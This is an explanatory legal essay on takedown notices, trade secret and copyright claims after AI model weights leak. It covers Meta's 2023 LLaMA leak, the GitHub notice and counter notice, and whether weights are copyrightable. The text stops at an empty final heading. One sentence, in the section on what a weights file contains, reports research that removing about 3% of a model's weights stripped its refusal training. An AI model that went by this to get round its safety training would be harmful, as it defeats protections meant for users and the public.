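# Takedown notices and copyright claims after AI model weights leak

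## Model weights, takedown notices and the rights a developer might claim

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine an AI model's outputs. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence. Others keep the weights on their own servers or share them only with people who accept conditions. A leak happens when the weights reach people the developer hasn't allowed to have them.

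After a leak, the developer usually asks the websites hosting copies of the weights to remove them. In the United States, the standard way to do this is to send a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The procedure is quick and cheap, but it covers only copyright complaints. It is legally unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted, so a developer who sends a notice may be claiming a right that does not exist.

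### What the file contains

Current AI models are neural networks, which work in layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = f(Wx + b). It multiplies x by a grid of weights W, adds another list of weights b, and applies a simple fixed function f. The result y goes into the next layer. Text is converted into numbers before the first layer, and the last layer's output is converted back into text.

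A weights file consists almost entirely of the weights and biases of each layer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the contents as multi-dimensional arrays of floating-point numbers (numbers with a decimal part). A model with seven billion of these numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

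The training code is separate from the weights it produces. Training starts with random weights. The code repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The final weights are saved in the file, and anyone with that file can run the finished model without the training code or the training data.

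Running the model requires inference software, which loads the weights and carries out the multiplications. Withholding this software protects developers very little. Weights usually come in a format that many programs can read, and Henderson and Lemley note that someone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software without much trouble, though very small differences sometimes determine whether the model works properly.

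Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's involvement. Users of a closed model, by contrast, send text to the company's servers and get text back, so the company can monitor their accounts and suspend them. Someone with the weights can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the weights also store that training, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing just 3% of a model's weights was enough to strip it out. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, while the computing needed to train the original may have cost a fortune. This difference in cost is the main commercial reason developers care about leaks, apart from their worries about misuse.

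### Whom the developer can hold to account

Suppose a developer offers its weights to academics who apply for them. A researcher accepts a licence that allows study, requires her to keep the file confidential and forbids her to pass it on. She downloads the file and uploads it to a public website. Someone who has never dealt with the developer downloads it from there and posts a second copy on his own page. The developer has three possible grounds for complaint, which differ mainly in how far they apply to people other than the researcher.

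Contract gives the developer a claim against the fewest people. The developer can sue the researcher for breaking her promise not to share the file, but it has no contract claim against the stranger, who promised nothing. Henderson and Lemley state the general rule that AI companies' terms bind, at most, the people who deal with the company. If weights have no copyright, the researcher could argue that her promise is unenforceable, because courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect.

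A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. The researcher breached a duty of confidence. The stranger's liability depends on what he knew. If the page where he found the file described it as a leak, or if he had read about the leak in the news, he knew or had reason to know that somebody had breached a duty, and the developer has a case against him. If the page looked like an ordinary release, the case is much weaker. A rival that trains a similar model through its own honest work has not misappropriated the secret. All of this assumes that the weights are still secret, which becomes harder to argue with every public copy.

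If copyright applies to model weights, it binds everyone, whether or not they promised the developer anything. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* that copyright gives the author of an original creative work exclusive rights over it, including the rights to copy, adapt and distribute it, and that anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes. Direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The stranger who took the file for an ordinary release would therefore infringe by copying it, and so would anyone who copied it from him, unless a defence such as fair use (which permits some unauthorised copying for purposes like research or criticism) applied.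 If copyright does not protect weights, the developer has no copyright claim against either the stranger or the researcher.

Copyright is also the only one of the three grounds that comes with a removal procedure. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, tells users that its DMCA process is only for copyright infringement, not for other complaints such as those about trademarks or sensitive data. A developer whose real complaint is a breach of confidence therefore has a strong reason to present it as a copyright claim.

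### From notice to restoration

The procedure is in section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which the DMCA added. Say the researcher put the file on GitHub. The developer writes to the agent whom GitHub has designated to receive complaints. Under the statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 17*, an effective notice must include substantially the following:

- the signature of someone authorised to act for the owner of the right;
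- the copyrighted work that the sender says somebody has infringed;
- the infringing material, with enough information for the host to find it;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement of good faith belief that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use;
- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

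Under the statute, the penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's statement that they have authority to act, although GitHub's guide implies that it covers the whole notice. The developer does not swear that the copy infringes, and need not explain why a table of numbers should count as a copyrighted work. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, but an honest belief in a doubtful legal theory is not a knowing misrepresentation. Nobody in government will have reviewed the claim either. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* confirms that an owner can send a notice without having registered the work, although the owner of a US work must register before suing.

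GitHub must then remove the file or disable access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no fixed deadline, and the U.S. Copyright Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. Once the file is down, GitHub must promptly tell the researcher.

The notice doesn't cover the stranger's page unless it identifies that page too. The developer has to find each copy and give its location, generally including forks on GitHub, which are other users' copies of a repository. When people share the file by torrent, there may be no host to notify. Their internet access providers carry the data but don't store the file, and Ochoa notes that section 512 exempts access providers from notice and takedown because they have nothing to take down.

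The researcher can accept the removal or send a counter notice. The counter notice must identify the removed file and state, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith it was removed because of a mistake or misidentification. Unlike the developer's oath, hers addresses the substance of the dispute. She must also give her name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agree to accept legal papers from the developer. An uploader outside the United States consents to be sued wherever the host may be found.

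GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* lists reasons users have given for calling a takedown a mistake, including that the complaining party does not have the copyright, that the user has a licence, and that fair use protects what the user did. An uploader who thinks that weights have no copyright would naturally give the first reason. That argument suits the stranger better than the researcher, who by signing would give the developer her address and her consent to a lawsuit, in which the developer might well add a claim that she broke her licence. Anonymity protects either of them only partly, because a copyright claimant can ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena that orders the host to identify an uploader. The request needs little more than a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration of purpose. A developer trying to learn who leaked a file could find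 the uploader's identity more useful than the removal.

GitHub passes the counter notice to the developer and warns that it will restore the file. To keep the file offline, the developer has to sue the uploader and tell GitHub that it has done so. Otherwise, GitHub must restore the file 10 to 14 business days after it received the counter notice, so the file stays offline for at least two weeks even if the developer never replies.

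A developer unsure of its copyright can send takedown notices at little cost. It has to decide whether to sue only if the uploader sends a counter notice, and it then has good reason to hesitate, because a judge might have to decide whether the copyright exists.

### Why the host removes first

The host does not have to decide who is right at any point in this sequence. GitHub passes notices between the parties and checks whether they meet the minimum requirements, but it leaves the merits to the parties and their lawyers.

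Hosts have a financial reason to act on takedown notices. A copyright owner who wins in court can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any actual loss. A site with millions of users cannot check everything they upload. Section 512 therefore offers a safe harbour, under which a host that meets certain conditions owes no money for infringing material that users store on its service. The host must have a designated agent and a working policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also act expeditiously to remove or block access to material when it learns that the material is infringing or receives a valid notice.

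Under the statute as published on govinfo, a host that removes material in good faith is also not liable to anyone for doing so, even if the material turns out not to infringe, provided that it notifies the uploader and honours a proper counter notice. GitHub therefore risks no liability by removing the researcher's upload if it meets those conditions. If it refuses because its own lawyers think that weights have no copyright, it gives up the safe harbour and relies on their being right. It could still avoid liability, since failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not make a host an infringer, and if there is no copyright there is nothing to infringe. But it would gain almost nothing by refusing. The U.S. Copyright Office stresses that compliance is always voluntary, but in practice hosts have an incentive to comply whether the claim is strong or weak.

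The incentives to comply with takedown notices have been slightly weaker since 25 March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet access provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The Court threw the verdict out. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that internet providers would now have little reason to comply with the DMCA.

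That probably goes too far for hosts. Ochoa thinks they will still want to follow notice and takedown, because the ruling concerned only contributory liability. A host stores the file on its own machines, so it may still face claims of direct infringement, or of vicarious liability for profiting from infringement it could stop. The safe harbour covers these claims as well. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026), in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, adds that compliance is cheap and gives a host a much better chance of ending a lawsuit early. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, are less sure where hosts stand. They welcome the decision on the whole, but expect platforms to argue that they lacked the necessary intent even after receiving a notice about a specific file.

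Trial courts have split on whether a host that leaves material up after notice can be a direct infringer. Six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company proceed against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored notices about 111 of the company's pictures. The judge reasoned that leaving the pictures up after notice could make Twitter a direct infringer, so the new limits on contributory liability did not affect that claim. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, considers the reasoning poor and can imagine the appeals court reversing all of it. He also points to a June 2026 decision in which another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), in *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, cautiously concludes from the Twitter ruling that a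 host that ignores concrete notices about specific works may still have to defend itself, at least at the stage where the court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. A notice that identifies one weights file and its address is about as concrete as a notice can be.

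## Meta's notices over the LLaMA leak in 2023

Meta was the first big technology company whose own AI model leaked to the public, according to the journalist Joseph Cox in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023). The model was LLaMA, a family of four text generators with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023, Meta began accepting applications for access from researchers in academia, government and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to agree to a non-commercial licence, according to the news article *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta decided case by case who got access.

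Many other people wanted LLaMA. It beat GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, on each of 20 benchmark tasks, and no model as strong was openly available for download at the time.

### The torrent and the first removal request

About a week after the release, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday.

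The link soon appeared on Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA. Anyone on GitHub can suggest a change to someone else's project through a "pull request", which other visitors can read before the owner decides whether to accept it. One user proposed adding the torrent link in a pull request titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which iiab.live lists as number 73. By 17 March another user had suggested, in number 109, that people download the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models.

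Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn (2023), told The Verge on 6 March that he had started the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. The link downloaded the weights directly from Meta's servers at about 220 megabytes a second, and Presser publicised it.

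He guessed that Meta had made a separate link for each approved applicant and could find the leaker by matching the link in the torrent to its records. If so, Meta could have identified someone bound by its licence. It is not publicly known whether Meta tried to do this.

Meta shut the link off within about two hours. Presser recorded the cut-off at 2:43 one morning that weekend in the README (the front page) of shawwn's *llama-dl* (2023), the GitHub repository he had set up to share the download. A later version of the README shows that by 3:58 he had copied all the weights to R2, a Cloudflare storage service, and changed his download script to fetch them from there. He chose R2 because Cloudflare does not charge for outgoing data, so thousands of people could each download hundreds of gigabytes at little cost to him.

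On Monday 6 March Meta told Reuters that it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers. In *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, Nellis quotes the company as conceding only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defending its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had left Meta with the disadvantages of both open and closed release. He told CyberScoop that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

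Meta was also asking for removals by then. Hugging Face lists a notice from Meta about LLaMA under the same date, 6 March. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the request public and warned users not to upload the weights. Cox reported this as a message from GitHub, but Hugging Face staff posted the text on their own site, as a *Report* on the page of the copy in question. They wrote that they were investigating, and asked both the uploader and Meta to respond in public if possible. A reply defending the upload called it just a "dataset dump" with no intention to infringe, and pointed to another LLaMA page on the site. Lack of intention is no defence to direct infringement. Cox found that the flagged copy was offline when he wrote his article.

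### The notice to GitHub

Meta acted against Presser's repository two weeks later, on 20 March 2023, when OpSec Online, a brand-protection company working for Meta, emailed GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). GitHub published the letter the next day.

Much of OpSec's letter reads like a form for pirated films. It complained that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content, and declared that nobody could "exhibit" that content without Meta's written permission. Streaming and exhibiting don't apply to a weights file. The letter and the Hugging Face request both use the phrase "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", so they probably came from one template. "Improper/unauthorized use" goes beyond copyright, and so beyond what a DMCA notice can cover.

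OpSec identified the copyrighted work by giving the name LLaMA, spelling out the abbreviation, and linking to Meta's blog post announcing the model. This did not make clear whether Meta was claiming the weights in all four sizes, the code it supplied for running them, or both. The blog post is also copyrighted, but nobody had copied it. Copyright ordinarily protects code but may not protect weights, and OpSec did not explain why the weights should count as a work.

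OpSec described the infringing material just as briefly, giving the repository's address without naming a file in it. It also asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. The letter does not mention a leak, the research licence or any duty of confidence.

The writer also stated, on the basis of a "representative number of forks", that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Under GitHub's rule for large fork networks, that statement was enough for GitHub to apply the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories, including the original. According to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024), GitHub handled a little over 2,000 notices in 2023, an average of about ten repositories each. Meta's notice accounted for roughly 2% of the repositories taken down that year.

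### What llama-dl contained

An archived copy of llama-dl contains two files, the README and a script called llama.sh, neither of which holds any weights. The script downloaded the four models, which total about 235 gigabytes, first from Meta's servers through the leaked link and then from Presser's copy at Cloudflare.

Users could download the weights by pasting one command into a terminal. Presser's final README reports a download time of 98 minutes on a server in Chicago, compared with about six hours by torrent at the speeds of early March. To check that the files were the same, he downloaded them through the original link and then opened the torrent in the same folder. His torrent program immediately began sharing the files, which it would have done only if they matched. This would have simplified Meta's case in one respect, because nobody could have disputed that the script downloaded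 exact copies of the weights.

Where those copies were stored matters more to an infringement claim. If copyright covers weights, Presser probably infringed it when he downloaded LLaMA and again when he put it on Cloudflare's servers for anyone to download. On GitHub, he published directions to a copy. Copyright does not protect a web address, and GitHub was not storing LLaMA, so the repository is a weak basis for a claim of direct infringement.

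Contributory infringement was a better argument for Meta, since the script's only use was to download LLaMA. In the README, Presser invited "fellow scientists and hackers" to enjoy the model before Facebook noticed and shut off the link. He also acknowledged that knowingly using a private download link meant for someone else might technically be illegal, though he thought Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing people. These facts would probably count against him even under the Supreme Court's narrower test in *Cox v. Sony*, since he openly encouraged the downloads and had built a tool for them.

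The notice procedure also covers links. Section 512 has a separate safe harbour for services that direct users to infringing material, and such a service must remove the link once it receives a valid notice. OpSec's word "facilitating" is broad enough to cover linking. On other occasions, GitHub has disabled repositories that contained only links. After the torrent site RARBG closed in May 2023, people saved its links in GitHub repositories, which others then copied. TorrentFreak reports that a single takedown request undid most of this work.

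Because llama-dl did not contain the weights, Meta had to show that the people who ran the script infringed, and also that Presser or the owners of the forks were responsible for helping them. The absence of the weights does not show that the notice was invalid.

Meta may have had a small copyright claim to the script. Presser wrote that it had come with the torrent, and he apologised to Mac users for some syntax that "they" had used in it, apparently meaning Meta's programmers. If llama.sh began as the download script that Meta gave to approved researchers, then Meta wrote part of what was on GitHub. Copyright protects computer code, but a script that just fetches a list of files involves few creative choices, so the protection would be thin. OpSec named the model in its claim, not the script.

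Disabling 403 repositories did not remove the copy of the weights at Cloudflare, and anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it. A notice to Cloudflare would have targeted the weights themselves, but it is unconfirmed whether Meta sent one. According to Presser, more than 140,000 people had seen his Twitter announcement by 6 March, two weeks before OpSec wrote to GitHub. He assumed that thousands had downloaded the model.

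### The counter notice and the restoration

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising an early 2024 Business Insider article by Kali Hays, reports that the affected user filed a counter notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, and that GitHub then restored the repository. Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action.

This summary of another outlet's reporting is imprecise on at least one detail. It describes the material as "some of the specifications" of LLaMA and says that Meta complained about code, which matches neither the contents of llama-dl nor the wording of the notice. The central claim has some independent support because the llama-dl page was online again in 2024 and 2025, but this does not establish why GitHub restored it. Meta could have withdrawn its notice, for example.

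GitHub's published copy of the notice includes a comment about the 403 repositories but none about a counter notice or a restoration. A counter notice dated 31 March 2023 circulates online, but the sender's name and address are still blank. It appears below an instruction to draft a reply arguing that neural networks trained on public data have no copyright, and a chatbot appears to have written it. There is no evidence that Presser sent it or anything based on it, so its arguments cannot safely be attributed to him.

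The date of the restoration is also unconfirmed. If Presser had replied on 21 March, the day GitHub published the notice, and GitHub had waited the statutory minimum of ten business days, the repository would have returned on 4 April. Plagiarism Today wrote that GitHub removed the material "briefly", which is consistent with a few weeks.

It is less clear what happened to the forks. According to TorrentFreak, GitHub's figures for 2023 include only 35 notices that were contested or withdrawn, which kept 65 repositories online. Had GitHub restored the whole LLaMA network and counted it there, the number of repositories would have been at least 403. GitHub may have restored only Presser's repository, or it may count restorations differently. If the forks did stay down, Presser's counter notice reversed only a tiny part of the takedown OpSec had requested, and about 400 other users lost their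 copies of a script that GitHub let Presser publish.

Meta did not sue, which is consistent with a restoration by counter notice, because a timely suit would have blocked one. It may have had several reasons, including that a suit would have required it to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. Its position was also somewhat embarrassing. Plagiarism Today mentions commentators, including Franklin Graves at IPWatchdog, who found it ironic that Meta had trained LLaMA on other people's copyrighted works without permission and then relied on copyright to protect the result. No court considered whether the notice was justified.

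Some people took Meta's rights seriously without receiving a notice. Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca by training LLaMA further to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the team withheld Alpaca's weights while discussing the matter with Meta. An identifiable university team had more to lose from a dispute than an anonymous uploader.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the release so lightly that it should have known LLaMA would spread. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. They worried about fraud,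 malware and harassment, and complained that LLaMA would write a message begging for money while posing as someone's son in trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do.

The senators granted that open models help research and competition, but objected that Meta seemed not to have considered beforehand what would happen if the weights leaked. They asked what risk assessments Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and which technical and administrative safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there.

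Blumenthal and Hawley asked what Meta had done since the release to track the distribution and use of LLaMA, and requested documents, "including any DMCA takedown notices, cease and desist letters, or similar efforts". They treated the notices as evidence of whether Meta had tried to limit the damage, and did not ask whether it had a copyright to enforce. A developer therefore has a reason to send notices even when it expects them to achieve little, because without them it would have a harder time persuading a legislator, or a judge in a trade secret case, that it tried to contain a leak.

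Meta had until 15 June to answer the senators. It is unclear whether Meta ever gave them copies of its notices, though the one to GitHub was already public online by that date.

On 18 July, less than four months after OpSec's letter, Meta released the next version of the model for public download under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). The release removed much of the commercial reason to pursue copies of the first version. In August 2026 a copy of the smallest original model was still available on Hugging Face, where the page for *llama 7b* includes a request that people use it only if Meta has granted them access.

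## The case that copyright covers model weights

Developers have rarely explained why copyright should cover weights. In its notice to GitHub, Meta called itself "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA, which left open whether it was claiming a copyright or something else. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, Meta's original research licence, grants rights "under Meta's copyright interests" and calls what Meta supplied "Software", defined as "any computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software". That definition doesn't mention weights, so it covers them only if they are a kind of software. Meta's *Llama 2 License* (2023) explicitly lists "trained model weights" among the licensed materials. By Llama 3.2, Meta was licensing its "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, wording that doesn't depend on copyright applying.

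A licence can't create a copyright, so the argument has to come from the statute. One of the fullest versions is a master's thesis from Taiwan, Chang's *Copyright-Related Legal Considerations for Large Language Model Weights* (2025), which concludes that weights are original expression fixed in a tangible medium and that US law should treat them as literary works. Fixation is the easy part to show, since a file on a disk is fixed. The developer also has to show that weights are the kind of thing copyright protects and that they contain some person's creative choices.

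Two hypothetical models help test this. One developer trains a large base model on trillions of words of web text collected and filtered by software. Another fine-tunes a small existing model on 2,000 conversations written by its own staff, so that the model answers like a sardonic butler.

### Weights as a computer program

Under the US Copyright Act, a computer program consists of instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to produce a particular result. It also counts works expressed in numbers as literary works, so a weights file is not disqualified just because it consists of numbers.

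Supporters of protection compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. A compiler produces object code from the human-readable source code that programmers write. In 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright protects object code as well as source code. Like weights, object code is numerical and unreadable to humans, so neither feature can rule out copyright in weights. Sousa e Silva raises the comparison in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024), a Wolters Kluwer blog article mainly about European law.

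The comparison with compiled software gives a developer little further support, because a compiler translates the programmer's choices from source code into object code. Training doesn't translate the training code into weights. The same code produces two very different models if a developer runs it once on recipes and once on court judgments.

A developer must also show that weights are instructions, not just data. The commands to multiply and add are in the inference software, and the weights may be only the numbers it works on, like the table of salaries that a payroll program reads. The developer can reply that the weights determine whether the same inference software translates French or writes poetry, and that the statute covers instructions used "indirectly". An article in Lawfare describes weights as working "solely as machine-readable instructions", although it does so to argue that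 the First Amendment should not protect them.

The best authority for this reading is a British patent case. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine it runs on. The case concerned a company's application to patent a system that used a neural network to recommend music and other media. European patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the company argued that its network was not a program. It won its appeal anyway, because the network needs hardware to run and the claim was therefore not to a program as such. According to IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), the judges would also treat a network as a program if a manufacturer had frozen its weights into a circuit. They saw no reason to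 distinguish instructions created by a computer from instructions created by a human.

This helps a developer less than it seems to, and a US court need not follow it. The program was the whole network, including the arrangement of its neurons, whereas a leaked file may contain little besides weights. The Court of Appeal had gone further in 2024 by treating the weights and biases themselves as the program, which a commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, NTU (2025), criticised as a technical misunderstanding. Because copyright protects authors, it must also consider whether a person or a machine produced the instructions, which patent law can ignore.

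Even if weights count as a program, it is uncertain how much protection the developer gets. *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (Duan, 2026) traces this uncertainty to a contradiction in the US statute, which protects computer code but excludes methods of operation, even though code is a method of operating a computer. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about this for decades, and the Supreme Court has twice left it unresolved. Under one approach, copyright protects any creative choice in a program, including choices that affect how it runs. Under another, it prevents little beyond literal copying, but even that would be enough after most leaks because the copies are exact. Duan's solution would leave the developer with practically no protection, because it covers only the parts of code that programmers write for other people to read, such as comments, spacing and certain names, and weights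 have no such parts.

These arguments are equally strong or weak for the web model and the butler model. Their files have the same form, and the source of the training data doesn't affect whether the numbers are instructions.

### Authorship through training choices

US copyright requires a human author, and nobody picks individual weights. The argument for authorship is that people choose which sources to train on and how much emphasis to give each one, which errors to penalise, and which examples to use in later tuning. Sousa e Silva thinks this high-level control could be enough to make someone the author, but calls it debatable whether the control is closely enough connected to the result, which is often unpredictable and uninterpretable.

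Photography is probably the most helpful precedent. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had produced the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and chosen the costume, background and lighting. A developer can argue that choosing the data and training objective is similar, though it can't predict the weights the way the photographer could roughly predict the picture.

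Decisions about AI-generated pictures offer some further support. The UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, describes a Chinese case in which the claimant won because he had determined certain details of an image through his prompts. The US Copyright Office is stricter, but it accepts human authorship where a person arranges or modifies AI-generated material creatively enough, for instance with a tool for selecting and placing individual elements. A developer who reads a model's answers, writes better ones and tunes the model again does something a little similar. However, the developer edits the answers rather than the weights, and nobody looks at how the weights change.

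The developer would have to prove that its choices were creative and that they shaped the weights. Creativity is hard to show for a model trained mostly on web text. More than four-fifths of the text Meta used to train LLaMA came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Choosing the rest of the mixture takes judgment, but the choice is hard to present as creative if engineers pick whichever mixture scores best in tests. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is ever enough for authorship of the weights.

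The butler model is a much better candidate for copyright protection. Its developer's staff invented a character and wrote his lines, and another team would have written different ones. Copyright already protects those conversations as text, so the dispute would be about whether their creativity survives in the weights. If the developer repeated the tuning with the conversations in a different random order, it would get a model that talks in much the same way but a file with slightly different numbers. The staff therefore determined the butler's manner but not the exact numbers. A photographer's claim would not fail because nobody chose each grain of the film, and a court might reason the same way about the weights.

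The butler model's developer could claim only what it added, because US copyright in a work based on earlier material covers just the new contribution. Whoever trained the small model it was built on might have a separate claim. Chang argues that tuned weights are a derivative work of the weights they started from. On that view, Stanford's Alpaca was a derivative work of LLaMA, and a developer could object to a stranger who tunes a leaked model and posts the result, as well as to one who posts the leak itself.

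Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* supports a narrower claim under EU law. It treats a machine learning model as a possible computer program, but one that copyright doesn't protect if nobody has a valid claim to be its author. If somebody does, copyright covers only the specific arrangement inside the model, and others are free to reproduce its functionality. That would be little use against a rival who trains a similar model, but an exact copy would reproduce the protected arrangement.

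### Weights as a compilation

The US statute defines a compilation as a work formed by collecting existing materials or data and selecting, coordinating or arranging them in an original way. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court held that effort alone does not make a work original, and it refused copyright in a telephone directory's listings because putting subscribers in alphabetical order takes no creativity. The cost of a training run therefore does not help show that the weights are an original compilation.

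The argument for copyright in model weights is more plausible when it is based on the training set than when it treats the weights as a compilation of numbers. Weights are not a compilation in the ordinary sense, because nobody gathered the numbers from somewhere else. Franceschelli and colleagues compare training to compression, with the weights as a smaller and usually imperfect encoding of the training set. If copyright protects the training set as a collection, the weights might be a copy of that collection, much as a zip file is a copy of a folder, or a derivative work based on it.

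This argument succeeds only if the developer made an original selection and the weights reproduce it. The web model probably has no original selection. Franceschelli and colleagues observe that developers have tended to gather as much data as possible, at least in the early years, which is nearly the opposite of careful selection. They think datasets for tuning a model in a specific domain are more likely to qualify. The butler conversations almost certainly would if the staff had picked the best 2,000 from a larger number of drafts.

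Reproduction is harder to show. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 17 bits per token and 16 bits per weight, the training data take up about 230 times as much space as the weights. The model can reproduce some passages, but nobody could work out from the file what the developer had selected or left out. The butler's developer might have a stronger case, because two thousand conversations would fit easily inside even a small model, but it would have to get the model to repeat them.

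Chang, who wants copyright to cover weights, rejects this argument and finds no substantial similarity between weights and training data. The web model's developer also has reason to avoid it, because telling a court that the weights contain a copy of the training set would give the people who wrote those web pages an argument that the weights contain copies of their work. The statute also denies protection to any part of a compilation that uses copyrighted material unlawfully.

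### The EU database right

The European Union has a database right that requires no creativity. Directive 96/9, adopted in 1996, gives the maker of a database 15 years of protection against extraction or reuse of a substantial part of it. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Sousa e Silva considers the right a strong candidate for protecting weights, and Franceschelli and colleagues think it arguably applies. Dreyfus, a French law firm, calls it ill-suited to them.

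The word "obtaining" causes the first difficulty. The British Horseracing Board spent heavily on organising races and recording who would run in them, and the bookmaker William Hill used the data. The EU's Court of Justice held that obtaining means seeking out and collecting existing independent materials, so money spent on creating the materials does not count. Training looks like creation because the weights did not exist before it.

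One of Sousa e Silva's answers is that weights represent information that was already in the training data. Another is that weights are only numbers, and numbers already exist, so training merely collects and organises them. But that argument would also apply to a list of runners, which is only names and numbers, and the racing board still lost. A third answer, which draws on the legal scholar Matthias Leistner, is that structuring raw data methodically may count as investment in *presenting* it. This is more promising because it doesn't require the weights to have existed beforehand, though it is odd to call weights a presentation of data when nobody can look anything up in them.

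The contents must also be independent of each other and individually accessible. In a case about football fixtures, *OPAP*, the Court of Justice explained that materials are independent if someone can separate them without affecting their value, and that there must be an index or some other means of retrieving each one. Software can easily retrieve any single weight from a file, but it is much less clear what use that weight would have without the others.

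Sousa e Silva relies here on *Verlag Esterbauer*, a later case which held that a topographical map could be a database. The court read the term broadly, asking whether the extracted material had value to an interested third party, even one who was not a typical user. But the geographical information that the publisher in that case took for its own cycle route maps was useful without the rest of the original map, whereas a single weight isn't useful without the rest of the model. The most database-like part of a text model is its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. Software can look up a row, and researchers compare rows to study how words are related. The table makes up about 2% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA. Dreyfus's view that a model does not consist of individually accessible data seems right for most of the other weights.

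Hand-written examples don't help a developer claim this right. The butler's developer created its conversations instead of collecting them, so the money spent writing them doesn't count as an investment in obtaining them. The web model's developer spent money collecting existing material, but that investment went into the training set, and a leak of the weights doesn't obviously leak the training set too.

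Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the EU database right. That rules out Meta's American parent company. European users of Llama 3.2 get their licence from Meta Platforms Ireland, which would have to show that it made the investment itself. A French developer such as Mistral AI would meet the requirement to be based in the EU. If it held the right, it could also act against people who fine-tuned its weights and republished them, as long as a substantial part of the original remained.

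### Computer-generated works in the United Kingdom

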